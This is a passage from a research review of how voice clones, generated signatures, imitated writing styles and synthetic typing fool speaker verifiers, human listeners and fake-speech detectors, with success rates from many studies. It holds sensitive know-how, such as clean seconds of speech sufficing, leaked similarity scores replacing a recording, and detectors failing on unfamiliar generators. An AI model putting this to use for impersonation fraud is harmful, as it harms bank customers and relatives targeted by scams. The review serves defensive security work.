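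Wang and colleagues don't report how often these verifiers, at the thresholds used, accepted ordinary strangers. Looser thresholds let in more clones, so some of the clone acceptance rates might fall under a bank's stricter settings. They probably wouldn't fall far enough to make the check safe, since the verifier that Hong and colleagues attacked had a strict threshold and still accepted many clones, though those clones were made from much more speech.

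Some of the targets were in the training data of the systems that imitated them, which can make a cloning system look better than it is. One voice converter had trained on a collection that supplied 108 of the targets. iFLYTEK accepted 91.25% of the converter's clones of these people, but only 0.62% to 29.52% of its clones of people from the other collections, depending on the collection. The text-to-speech results depend less on this overlap. Program B had trained on audiobook recordings, and the ECAPA verifier accepted 82.45% of the program's clones of audiobook readers and 80.22% of its clones of 4,495 people who had donated recordings to a separate collection.

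The researchers also varied the length and quality of the recordings they cloned, which came from 2,418 audiobook readers. Clones made from five seconds of speech succeeded 64.64% of the time, compared with 80.11% for 15 seconds and 84.62% for 30 seconds. Noise had a larger effect, cutting the success rate to 3.64% when the background was as loud as the voice. Wenger and colleagues had also found that noisy samples ruined their clones. A recording from a crowded room might therefore be of little use to an attacker, but a few clean seconds from an online talk would often be enough.

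### A bank's app and a messaging app

The bank, which Wang and colleagues do not name, lets customers approve transfers and withdrawals by voice. Its app displays a new random eight-digit number each time, and the customer reads it aloud. WeChat has each user read the same eight-digit number at every login.

The 18 volunteers, eight men and ten women, were all students in their twenties and thirties. The researchers enrolled the volunteers' voices from recordings of spoken digits, cloned them with programs A and B, and replayed the clones through a phone. Using the clones, they logged in to WeChat accounts, made a transfer in the bank's app and withdrew cash from a machine.

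The bank's app accepted 45.37% of program A's clones, and within three attempts it accepted at least one for 69.45% of the volunteers. For program B, the figures were 31.48% and 66.67%. Wang and colleagues' results show that 45.37% is the success rate per attempt, but their introduction mistakenly gives it as the share of victims.

Asking users to read out a random number did not protect the bank from cloned voices, because a text-to-speech program can read out any number. The bank's app accepted clones more often than WeChat, which never changes the number, although the two apps probably also differ in their verifiers and thresholds.

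The bank also required other proof of identity, which the researchers did not try to get past. The 69.45% is therefore the rate at which the voice check failed, and a thief with only a cloned voice would have emptied a smaller share of accounts, perhaps none. Wang and colleagues mention that text-message codes, checks for a live speaker and monitoring of customers' behaviour could make a real attack less likely to succeed. The conference's reviewers noted that outsiders know little about the voice checks in either app.

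The volunteers' recordings were also better than most attackers could get. They were clean, and for half the clones the volunteer had read out the ten digits, so the cloning program had samples of the sounds it needed. On WeChat, clones made from ordinary speech succeeded 23.89% of the time with program A and 16.67% with program B, compared with 36.11% and 31.67% for clones made from digits. The bank's figures would probably also be lower with ordinary speech.

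### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt on every person had the same chance of success p, and earlier failures made no difference, the share of people compromised within n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For program A and the bank's app, p is 0.4537 and n is 3. The chance of failing three times in a row is 0.5463³, or about 0.163, so we would expect about 84% of people to be victims, but the observed share was 69.45%. The same calculation for the other app results gives these figures.

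| App and cloning program | Success per attempt | Attempts | Victims expected | Victims observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, program A | 45.37% | 3 | 84% | 69.45% |
| Bank, program B | 31.48% | 3 | 68% | 66.67% |
| WeChat, program A | 30.00% | 10 | 97% | 57.36% |
| WeChat, program B | 24.17% | 10 | 94% | 80.56% |

The shortfall is most likely because some people are harder to imitate than others. As an extreme example, suppose that program A succeeded on 61.6% of attempts with 73.6% of customers and always failed with the rest. The overall success rate per attempt would be 0.736 × 0.616, or about 45%. Within three attempts, the program would succeed at least once with nearly everyone in the first group, or about 69% of all customers. Both figures match the results for the bank. Further attempts would add at most another four percentage points, because the program would always fail with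 the second group. Real people presumably differ by degrees instead of falling into two groups.

The bank's figures alone are weak evidence for this, because the gap between 84% and 69% amounts to only two or three of the 18 volunteers, and program B shows almost no gap. The evidence from ten attempts is stronger. On WeChat, program A should have compromised 17 or 18 volunteers but compromised only about ten. Wenger and colleagues' results for Azure show the same pattern. With an average success rate of about 25%, ten attempts should have produced at least one success for about 95% of their 40 speakers, but they did so for only 62.5%.

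The quality of the recording may also explain part of the difficulty. Each set of attempts on a volunteer used clones made from the same recording, so a poor recording would spoil all of them, and an attacker with a better recording of that person might succeed. A volunteer whom three clones failed to impersonate in this experiment is therefore not necessarily safe.

A limit on failed attempts gives a bank only partial protection. Cutting the limit from three attempts to one would have reduced the share of victims for program A from about 69% to 45%, but it would also have locked out every genuine customer whom the system rejected once by mistake. The limit applies to each account separately, so it does not restrict how many customers a criminal can target.

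### Who was easier to imitate

Wenger and colleagues found large differences between men and women in how often clones were accepted. In one collection, Azure accepted 47.3% of the clones of women and 7.8% of the clones of men, but the test involved only 20 speakers. Wang and colleagues compared 4,672 men with 2,375 women and allowed for differences between cloning systems and verifiers. Clones of women succeeded only 0.26 percentage points more often, which could easily be due to chance.

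Age made a small difference. Teenagers were the easiest to imitate, and clones of people in their seventies succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often. An attacker would gain little from choosing targets by age or sex, and no large group of customers can assume its voices are hard to copy.

In Wenger and colleagues' tests, Resemblyzer accepted all the clones of native English speakers but only 65% of the clones of non-native speakers. Wang and colleagues' results for program A, which include 31 speakers of Nigerian English, show that the effect of accent depends on the verifier.

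| Verifier | Clones of Nigerian English speakers accepted | Clones of all speakers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA | 58.71% | 91.37% |
| ResNet | 96.45% | 96.59% |
| Resemblyzer | 19.03% | 76.85% |
| iFLYTEK | 94.84% | 77.21% |

Clones of these speakers' voices were among the least likely to pass Resemblyzer and among the most likely to pass iFLYTEK. Accent may not be the cause, since recording conditions also differed between the collections. A person whose clones fail at one bank may be an easy target at another that uses a different verifier.

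### Smart speakers and the companies' responses

Smart speakers were worse than the apps at rejecting cloned voices. The researchers played each device three cloned commands per volunteer, one for each task, from a metre away. TmallGenie obeyed every clone from program A and all but one from program B. The Echo obeyed every clone from program A except three of the 18 purchase commands. With program B's clones, it recognised 14 of the 18 as the owner, revealed private information to ten and completed a purchase for seven.

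Each of these rates is based on 18 attempts. The researchers did not report whether the devices also accepted strangers, although Wenger and colleagues had found that Alexa sometimes did. Makers of smart speakers have a reason to set loose thresholds, since they use voice profiles mainly to tell members of a household apart, and owners get annoyed when a device keeps refusing them. But the same profile becomes a security check once it can approve a payment.

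Wang and colleagues reported their findings to Amazon, Alibaba, WeChat and the bank. Amazon, Alibaba and the bank acknowledged the problem. The bank asked the researchers to delay publication by six months, and Alibaba worked with them on countermeasures. WeChat had already received a similar report from Wenger and colleagues. It allowed six voice logins a day at the time of that earlier report, but more than ten before blocking access when Wang and colleagues tested it.

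### Listeners and detectors

A bank that doesn't trust its voice verification could ask staff to listen for cloned voices or install software to detect them. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on voices they had cloned.

The 30 listeners were aged 18 to 30, half of them women, and knew that any recording might be a clone. Each heard 100 pairs, one genuine recording and one clone, and said whether each recording was genuine and whether the same person spoke in both.

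| Cloning system | Clones that listeners called genuine | Clones that listeners matched to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial text to speech | 68.17% | 67.00% |
| Program A | 51.83% | 61.50% |
| Program B | 62.17% | 56.17% |
| Voice converters | 35.17% and 37.67% | 56.67% and 43.00% |

Listeners judged the genuine recordings to be genuine only 69% of the time, so they trusted the commercial clones almost exactly as often as real speech. The last column is harder to interpret because no pair contained two genuine recordings. So the experiment does not show how often these listeners would have recognised two real recordings as the same person's voice.

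Wang and colleagues found no significant differences by the listener's age or sex and emphasise attitude instead. Listeners with a negative view of voice cloning called 53.1% of clones genuine, compared with 64.4% for the others. But the two groups had only 20 and ten people, and the paper reports no significance test for this difference, so it could be due to chance. Even the listeners with a negative view accepted more than half of the clones, so suspicion alone is unlikely to make bank staff good at spotting them.

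The researchers also ran two detectors, AASIST and SSL-AS, that use sound to detect synthetic speech. AASIST had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.13% on a standard test from 2019, and SSL-AS had one of 2.85% on a standard test from 2021. On the new clones, AASIST's average EER was 46.14%, close to guessing, and SSL-AS's was 16.24%. A bank that used SSL-AS at the threshold where the two error rates are equal would miss about one clone in six and wrongly flag about one genuine customer in six. Against the commercial service's clones, SSL-AS's EER was 25.70%.

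AudioSeal, a tool from Meta, relies on cloning programs to add an inaudible mark to their output, which a detector then looks for. When the researchers added AudioSeal's mark to their clones, the detector made almost no errors. When the clones had no mark, or one from another tool, the average EER was about 85%, because there was no AudioSeal mark to find. The method therefore depends on every cloning program adding a mark that the bank's software can read, and an attacker using an open-source program has no reason to add one.

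### Similarity scores as a substitute for a recording

Some verification services report the similarity score along with the decision to accept or reject. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* that an attacker can use these scores instead of a recording of the victim, with a success rate of up to 91.65% after 50 scores. An operator can remove this source of information by returning only the decision and keeping the score out of any data sent to the customer's device.

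### Tests since 2025

The cloning systems in Wang and colleagues' study are older than the Qwen and ZONOS models, so current clones are probably better. Commercial verifiers may have improved too.

*Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?* (Roegner, Werner and Braun, 2026) tested Phonexia's Voice Inspector, a commercial product that forensic experts use to compare recordings. The researchers cloned one German man's voice 30 times with a commercial service and 30 times with an open-source model, from one or two recordings of him, and compared the clones with four other genuine recordings. The product judged the speakers to be different in 81% of the 300 comparisons, but this result depended heavily on how the researchers used the genuine recordings.

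| Comparison | Commercial clones rejected | Open-source clones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clone against one genuine recording | 100% | 90% |
| Clone against all four genuine recordings combined | 50% | 0% |

The overall figure is high because 240 of the 300 comparisons used a single genuine recording. When the researchers combined the recordings, the product rejected only 15 of the 60 clones. This result is more relevant to banks, whose templates usually combine several sentences. The product made no mistakes on genuine pairs, but the experiment included only ten of them and used one voice. The experiment still shows that a commercial product can reject nearly all clones in one mode and accept most of them in another.

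Cloned voices are also a problem for human experts. Forensic voice examiners often report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the suspect had spoken than if somebody else had. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two examiners gave modern clones ratios that overlapped with those of four genuine recordings. The examiners usually recognised clones from an older open-source program as synthetic, but had more trouble with those from a commercial service.

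The comparison is correct when it gives a good clone a high ratio, because the clone does resemble the suspect's voice. The examiners tested whose voice a recording resembled but had no separate, calibrated test of whether a person had produced it. A court that heard only the ratio could conclude that the suspect had spoken words that software generated.

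## Studies of whether people notice an imitation

A bank clerk on the phone, a relative answering a call and an official comparing two signatures all check identity without a stored template. Like a verification system, they can judge whether a sample resembles the person it is supposed to come from. They can also judge whether a human produced it, which a verification system does not test. Many experiments test only one of these judgments, and the two can differ a lot.

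### Cloned voices of strangers

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) put the two questions to separate groups. They recorded 220 American speakers and used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone each voice from two of that speaker's recordings. To test identity, they played 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. A listener guessing at random would answer "same person" half the time.

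| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers, median listener |
|---|---|
| Two genuine recordings of one person | 100% |
| A genuine recording and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Genuine recordings of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |

The last row is close to a false match rate for human listeners, measured with impostors whom software had picked for their resemblance to the target. Cloning raised this rate from 11.1% to 83.3%. The first row gives the baseline that was missing for the 30 listeners in Wang, Chen and colleagues' study. Listeners noticed some difference, since 58.6% accepted every genuine pair but only 26.6% accepted every pair that included a clone.

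Another 300 listeners heard two examples each of real and AI-generated clips, then judged clips one at a time as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the genuine clips and 60.8% of the clones, compared with 50% expected from guessing. About one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested only whether voices sounded human, so their results don't show whether the clones resembled their targets. They ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each. The experiments used 40 genuine voices reading a sentence, 40 clones of those voices made from about four minutes of speech each, and 40 generic AI voices that copied nobody.

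| Voices in the experiment | Genuine voices judged human | Clones judged human | Generic AI voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and generic | 81% | Not included | 41% |
| Genuine and cloned | 62% | 58% | Not included |
| All three kinds | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Averaged over clones and genuine voices, Lavan and colleagues' listeners were right 52% of the time in the second experiment and 51% in the third, barely better than guessing. Barrington and colleagues' listeners averaged about 64%. Editing may explain part of the gap. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every clip and regenerated clones that had audible faults. In Barrington and colleagues' test, the six recordings that every listener judged correctly were all genuine and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations.

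However, an attacker can add hesitations to an AI voice. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues wrote "um", pauses and small repetitions into the opening lines of four scam calls. Two generic AI voices and two hired American men performed the same scripts. The 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly, often with moderate or high confidence. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. Reading out someone else's hesitations may have made the men sound artificial, and 16 clips are too few to show that people do worse than guessing.

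### People and software on the same clips

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments of whether speech clips were real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech generators, and a software detector judged the same clips. The researchers compared the results with those of a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 generators.

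| Share judged correctly | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips, people | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips, people | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| All clips, detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The drop in the score for real speech doesn't prove that people have become more suspicious of ordinary calls, although Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech. Better fakes in a test can lower that score on their own. Lavan and colleagues' listeners judged the same 40 genuine recordings human 81% of the time when they were mixed with generic voices and 62% of the time when they were mixed with clones. The 2026 game also drew some of its genuine clips from a newer collection, which could have affected the score too.

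There is also reason for some caution about the detector's lead. Müller and Choong built it themselves and trained it partly on internal data, so it may have learned from fakes much like those in the game. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech. People did worst on commercial generators, where they were right 61.3% of the time. The detector did worst on generators that work like language models, where it was right 83.7% of the time and people 65.9%. A detector can do much worse on clones unlike its training data, as AASIST did on Wang, Chen and colleagues' clones.

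Müller and Choong propose sending clips to people when the detection software is unsure. This helps only if people and software make different mistakes, and the evidence on that conflicts. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a finding from the earlier game that people and software tended to fail on similar kinds of fake, while Müller and Choong cite other work in which the errors of people and software complemented each other.

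Practice helps only a little. Players who learned the right answer after every clip improved from 67.0% in their first five rounds to 71.0% after more than 15, and then stopped improving. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech without making their judgements more accurate. Similarly, in Erscoi and Kinnunen's *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 people asked to mark the synthetic parts of recordings found fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict, yet rated its quality differently from that of real speech.

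Modest accuracy is of little use to a bank because most callers are genuine. If a call centre received 10,000 calls, ten of them made with cloned voices, and its clerks were as accurate as Barrington and colleagues' listeners, the clerks would catch six of the clones and wrongly suspect about 3,260 genuine customers. Only about one suspicion in 540 would be correct, and clerks would soon learn to ignore their doubts.

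### Voices the listener knows

Barrington, Lavan and Müller and their colleagues all tested people mostly on strangers' voices. Someone who has known the speaker for years remembers the real voice much better, so these experiments probably understate how often a relative would notice a clone.

In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. People who knew a voice rated its clone lower than the real recording, or about the same, for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clone higher. This suggests that familiar listeners were sensitive to how accurate the copy was, although the study measured their impressions, not whether they could detect a clone. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*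 (2026), people who watched an animated character speak in a familiar person's cloned voice often recognised the voice but pointed out differences from the original.

Studies give mixed results on whether knowing a speaker's voice helps listeners detect a clone. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) had 28 Spanish speakers judge whether celebrity interviews were genuine or cloned. The listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't, which is not a significant difference. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people that found a much larger gap, about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) describe a contrary result, in which listeners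 recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time.

*Synthetic celebs fabricated family*, from the British security research centre CREST, suggests that a listener's personal experience of a speaker can also override an objective judgement of the voice. CREST's researchers had tested celebrity voices and left those of family and friends for later work. In López-Jareño and colleagues' study, knowing a language well helped more than knowing a voice. The Spanish listeners scored 65.8% on Spanish clips and 55.2% on Japanese ones.

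The experiment most like a real fraud, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), had 14 participants in seven pairs of relatives or friends. Researchers cloned the voice of one person in each pair and used it in a simulated scam call to the other, which appeared to come from a number the recipient trusted. The familiar voice and number were highly persuasive. Participants expected the scam to work especially well in a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they saw was agreeing on a codeword. Seven calls are too few to establish a success rate, and the trusted number may have mattered as much as the voice.

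### How a real call differs from a listening test

Laboratory tests make people look better at noticing clones than they would be on the phone. Most participants know that some clips are fake, and in most tests about half are. Someone who answers a call has no such warning and rarely hears a clone. The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' identity test weren't told about AI, which is more realistic, but they were still concentrating on the voices. A phone line also discards part of the sound, which can hide faults that a participant with headphones would hear.

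Real victims are often hurried or frightened as well. Gohsen and colleagues tested a mild form of this pressure by having 30 people judge newsreaders' voices while watching for a sequence of digits on a screen. Accuracy was 66% with the extra task and 68% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 11 of the 30 found it easier to judge the voices without the digits, so the task may have been too easy to show how well someone who believes a relative is in danger would do. Real pressure probably lowers accuracy more than this task did.

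Other test conditions make people look worse at noticing imitations than they are. The clips usually last a few seconds, while a scam call can go on for many minutes and the victim can ask questions. In a follow-up by Barrington and colleagues with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones and 83.3% for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest that people who doubt a caller should keep the conversation going with open-ended questions.

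Researchers also choose their fakes carefully. López-Jareño and colleagues made at least three versions of each voice clone and had at least three people agree on which to use. A criminal can also pick the best version of a recorded message but has less time to choose during a live conversation, so people may notice a clone more easily when it has to answer questions.

Even a perfect measure of how often people detect an imitation would not show how many would obey the caller. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else, whether or not the listener thought the voice was AI. Bhatti and colleagues also cite research on telephone scams in which people often complied despite saying they were suspicious.

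### Generated signatures and handwriting

There is far less evidence on handwriting. *Generative adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (2025) describes a generator that forged signatures from a few examples, and tests whether traditional forensic examination could reject them. The examination could reject the forgeries, but mostly because the images were of poor quality, which the researchers expect to improve. A better generator could overturn the finding.

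OSAC (2026), the US body that coordinates forensic science standards, lists a need for research on whether document examiners can distinguish machine-generated writing from natural handwriting, and notes that little exists. A separate form, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures*, covers the effect of AI on examiners' work. Testing whether examiners can tell the two kinds of writing apart would be practical, because researchers could add generated samples to the design of an FBI-funded study described in Scientific American, in which 86 examiners each made 100 comparisons of writing by 230 people.

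Tests with human forgers give some idea of who would notice an imitation. *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability* (Scurich, 2024) compared forensic examiners with 101 novices. The examiners outperformed the novices on signatures of medium and high complexity but not on simple ones. Simple signatures were also the ones that Belem de Oliveira and Guest's forgers learned to imitate. A clerk who compares signatures at a counter is closer to the novices, and sending a simple signature to an expert might add little.

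### Imitating the way someone writes

Someone who doubts an email has no voice or handwriting to check and must rely on the wording. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models copy the style of ordinary people, using news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 authors. They gave each model five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another of the author's texts, and asked it to write that text in the author's style.

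The researchers scored the results with authorship verifiers, programs that judge whether one person wrote two texts. The verifiers were right 88% to 91% of the time on genuine writing. The researchers compared each generated text with the author's own version. As a baseline, they also gave four of the six models the summary without any samples.

| Kind of writing | Accepted as the author's, with five samples | Accepted as the author's, with no samples |
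|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% to 97% | 93% to 94% |
| Emails | 96% to 97% | 85% to 86% |
| Forum posts | 50% to 66% | 49% to 57% |
| Blogs | 17% to 21% | 8% to 10% |

The verifiers accepted most of the news articles and emails written by a model that had never seen the author's writing and so could not have learned their style. They were probably responding largely to the subject and format, which the summary supplied. The acceptance rates in the first column are therefore weak evidence that the models had mastered the style of journalists and office workers. Giving the models samples of the author's writing raised acceptance by only two to four percentage points for news and about 11 for emails. For blogs, it roughly doubled the acceptance rate, but about four in five imitations still failed.

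Wang, Tripto and colleagues also used the commercial detector GPTZero to test whether the texts looked human. It classified at least 99% of the genuine texts as human. The highest rate for any model was 54%, for emails by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and most rates were far lower. GPTZero almost never classified articles, posts or blogs by the two OpenAI models as human, perhaps because its developers had tuned it to recognise those models' writing. An imitation could therefore pass as the right author's work and still be classified as machine-written.

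No human readers took part, and they might be better or worse than the verifier at noticing an imitation. A verifier may react to small habits of punctuation and word choice that a busy colleague would miss, while a friend might notice an odd greeting or a missing nickname. Email readers usually also see the sender's address, and they may not think about style at all if a message comes from a colleague's real account.

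Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference in the experiment, but the researchers chose not to train a model on one person's writing, because ordinary users rarely have enough text. An attacker who had broken into a mailbox might have thousands of messages. The models date from May 2024 to April 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the low scores for blogs and forum posts are not a reliable guide to how well a model could imitate someone now.

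## Tests of defences against synthetic traits

Neither a bank's verifier nor its staff can reliably reject a cloned voice, but the bank can keep checking voices and add a defence that looks for signs of a fake. The strength of the evidence for such a defence depends on how hard its tests were. In the easiest tests, the fakes come from generators whose output the developers used to build the defence. Harder tests use fakes from other generators. The hardest tests use an adaptive attacker, who adjusts the fakes to get past the defence. Most published tests do not include an adaptive attacker, although criminals can adapt in the same way.

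### One detector, familiar and unfamiliar fakes

In a January 2026 experiment, Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of 25 men and 25 women from a public collection of Mandarin speech. Each of three open-source systems generated 20 minutes of speech per person. The verifier, trained on more than a million clips, accepted 0.01% of strangers.

| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
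|---|---|---|
| First text-to-speech system | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Second text-to-speech system | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Voice converter | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The threshold was probably a little under 0.6, because clones from the system that averaged 0.558 passed slightly less than half the time, and clones from the one that averaged 0.598 passed slightly more than half the time. A threshold high enough to stop most of the second system's clones would fall in the middle of the genuine range, so the bank would reject many of its customers.

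Hong and colleagues therefore tested a separate detector that classifies speech as real or synthetic, regardless of who is speaking. One part had learned general features of speech from 436,000 hours of recordings in many languages, and a second part used those features to separate real speech from fake. They trained the detector on 30 of the 50 speakers, tuned it on ten and tested it on the remaining ten.

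| Test of the detector | EER |
|---|---|
| New speakers, same three cloning systems | 0.83% |
| The same test with added background noise | 16.24% |
| Two English collections from 2021 | 3.48% and 4.59% |
| Eight newer text-to-speech systems | 24.84% |

The researchers easily reduced the noise problem by adding artificial distortion to the training recordings, which lowered the EER in noise to 2.55%. They present the English collections as a test of another language, but the fakes in them also came from generators that the detector had not been trained on. The detector performed well on fakes from those generators, which were several years old, and badly on fakes from the newest ones.

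The last test used only 326 clips, 157 genuine and 169 synthetic, or about 21 for each new generator. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the detector wrongly flagged about 39 genuine clips and missed about 42 fakes. With so few clips, chance alone could put the error rate anywhere from roughly 18% to 32%. The drop in performance is therefore real, but the test can't show which of the eight generators caused most of it. Most of the fakes came from closed systems or public demonstrations, for which developers tend to pick their best clips. Differences in recording conditions may also explain part of the rise in errors.

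### Why detectors learn the traces of particular generators

A detector learns by sorting genuine and fake clips, and it will use any difference that works. If every fake in the training data contains a faint hum that real recordings lack, a detector that responds only to the hum will sort those clips correctly but classify any fake without the hum as genuine. The training does not require it to learn what all human speech has in common.

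Many generators produce the final sound wave with a component called a vocoder, which can leave small irregularities in the signal. Hong and colleagues found that many of the detector's failures involved generators with natural intonation and breathing. They concluded that the detector had learned a narrow set of cues because the three systems used in its training relied on vocoders.

The same thing happened to AASIST on clones from Wang, Chen and colleagues, and to a typing detector in a study by DeAlcala and colleagues. Developers can add each new generator to the training data, but Hong and colleagues estimate that new designs appear monthly while retraining takes months or years.

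Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough*, found a related weakness using 1,248 clips based on the voices of 12 people. Some clips mixed real and synthetic speech. Detectors trained on older collections did poorly on these mixtures because those collections mostly label a whole clip as real or fake. After further training on the new collection, the best detector was right more than 97% of the time, but only on familiar fakes from a very small group of speakers.

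### ASVspoof 5 and later results

Much of the evidence on voice detectors comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe the fifth edition, which used recordings from volunteers in many different settings. *ASVspoof 5* (2025), the organisers' paper on the data, reports about 2,000 speakers and 32 methods of producing fake speech.

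The organisers gave entrants eight kinds of fake for training and eight others for development, then tested them on 16 more (*Spooftral*, 2026). The final test has 680,774 clips (*Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, 2026), about 2,000 times as many as Hong and colleagues' set of newer fakes.

For the first time, the organisers also included adversarial attacks, which are fakes altered specifically to mislead the software. Contributors tested their attacks on stand-in detectors. This made the test harder than an ordinary one on unseen generators, but the attackers could not adapt to the entrants' own detectors. The attacks greatly worsened the performance of the organisers' baseline systems, and the entries did much better. In a later paper of the same name, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) analyse the results of 53 teams and report that performance dropped under adversarial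 attacks.

The challenge ranks detectors by a score that weights the two kinds of error by how serious and how common they would be. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that gives every clip the same answer scores 1. The best entry that was allowed to train on outside data scored 0.0750. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (November 2026) reported a detector that scores 0.00361, with an EER of 0.14%. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes for 15 of the 16 attacks, including both adversarial ones. At an EER of 0.14%, a detector would miss about 760 of the 542,086 fakes and wrongly flag about 190 of the 138,688 genuine clips.

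This is the best published evidence that a broadly trained detector can catch fakes across many generators and recording conditions, including real telephone connections. It does not show how well the detector would work against future clones, because the developers built it about two years after the challenge's organisers had assembled the fakes. A bank's detector is usually older than the software its attackers use. The developers also did not have to follow the challenge's rules on training data, and they call the comparison with its entrants contextual.

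Other follow-ups show how much the training data matters. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system that combines a verifier with a detector. The detector's EER was 0.16% on the collection it was trained on. The combined system's cost score, which also counts strangers the verifier accepts, was 0.0375 on that collection and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

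*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a score of 0.092 on ASVspoof 5 for a system trained on the challenge's own data. Its developers also trained it with all seven compression formats used in the test, which makes the test easier. A bank that knows which formats its phone lines use could sensibly do the same.

Whether a call centre could use a detector would depend on whether the fakes were familiar to it. If ten of 10,000 calls came from cloned voices, as in the example of the clerks, a detector with the 0.14% EER for familiar fakes would catch practically all ten and wrongly flag about 14 genuine customers. At the 24.84% EER for unfamiliar fakes, it would catch seven or eight and wrongly flag about 2,480 customers.

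### Guarantees about a detector's errors

An ordinary test measures a detector's performance only on the clips tested. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) proposes using many clips from one speech generator to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the detector will mistake a new clip from that generator for genuine speech.

Let Z be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the detector assigns to a fake clip being genuine. The detector makes a mistake when Z is above ½. For any positive number t,

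chance of a mistake ≤ average of e^(t(Z − ½))

The inequality holds because the averaged quantity is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the detector makes a mistake. Suppose four fake clips get Z values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the detector is wrong about one of the four. With t set to 3, the four terms are 0.30, 0.30, 0.41 and 1.82, which average 0.71. The limit of 71% is correct but far above the true error rate of 25%.

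Kushnir and colleagues average over several large batches of generated clips, since averaging over every clip a generator might produce is impossible. They take the highest batch average and raise it to allow for sampling error. For the text-to-speech systems they tested, they calculated a chance of under 0.4% that the resulting limit was too low.

Kushnir and colleagues used a detector trained on a dozen or so public collections, including ASVspoof 5. For six text-to-speech systems, the upper limits on its error rate ranged from 14% to 52%. After further training on a tenth of the clips from each system, the limits fell to between 6% and 27%. Of the two voice-cloning systems, the one whose output was already in the training data had an average limit of 1.5%, and the other had an average of 42%. Some of these limits may be much higher than the true error rates, as in the example, and Kushnir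 and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't always show whether a high limit is due to a loose estimate or a bad detector.

They also tested how well the detector works when the sound is altered. When they removed the high frequencies, as a phone line does, they could guarantee an error rate below 5% for 99% of clips. With moderate background noise, they could guarantee this for fewer than half.

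These guarantees cover only the generators that the researchers sampled. An operator can't calculate a limit for a generator it doesn't have. The method also assumes that clips arrive at random, but an adaptive attacker chooses which clips to submit.

### Detecting machine-generated typing

For typing, the equivalent defence is software that checks whether a person is at the keyboard. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, studied this defence against attacks in which a USB device poses as a keyboard and types commands into a computer. Their detector uses only hold times and flight times. It needs no template of the user's typing and is not given the keys the user pressed.

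One test used 18,816 recorded typing sessions and artificial versions of them with the same keys but new times. Twelve generators supplied the new times. Five were simple, five used statistics that depend on the preceding keys, and two were neural networks trained on human typing.

A simple classifier trained on one generator and given 70 keystrokes detected that generator with an AUC above 0.9, and this held for all 12 generators. It often did much worse on generators it had not been trained on. A classifier trained on a mixture of four generators had an AUC above 0.9 for nine of the 12 and 0.887, 0.714 and 0.712 for the others. Two of those three were in the mixture, so the classifier had learned less about each generator when its training data was more varied.

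More complex generators were not consistently harder to detect. Classifiers trained on two of the statistical generators also caught typing from the neural networks, but classifiers trained on the neural networks often missed simpler fakes. This suggests that a defender needs training examples from each distinct method of generating typing, not only the most advanced one.

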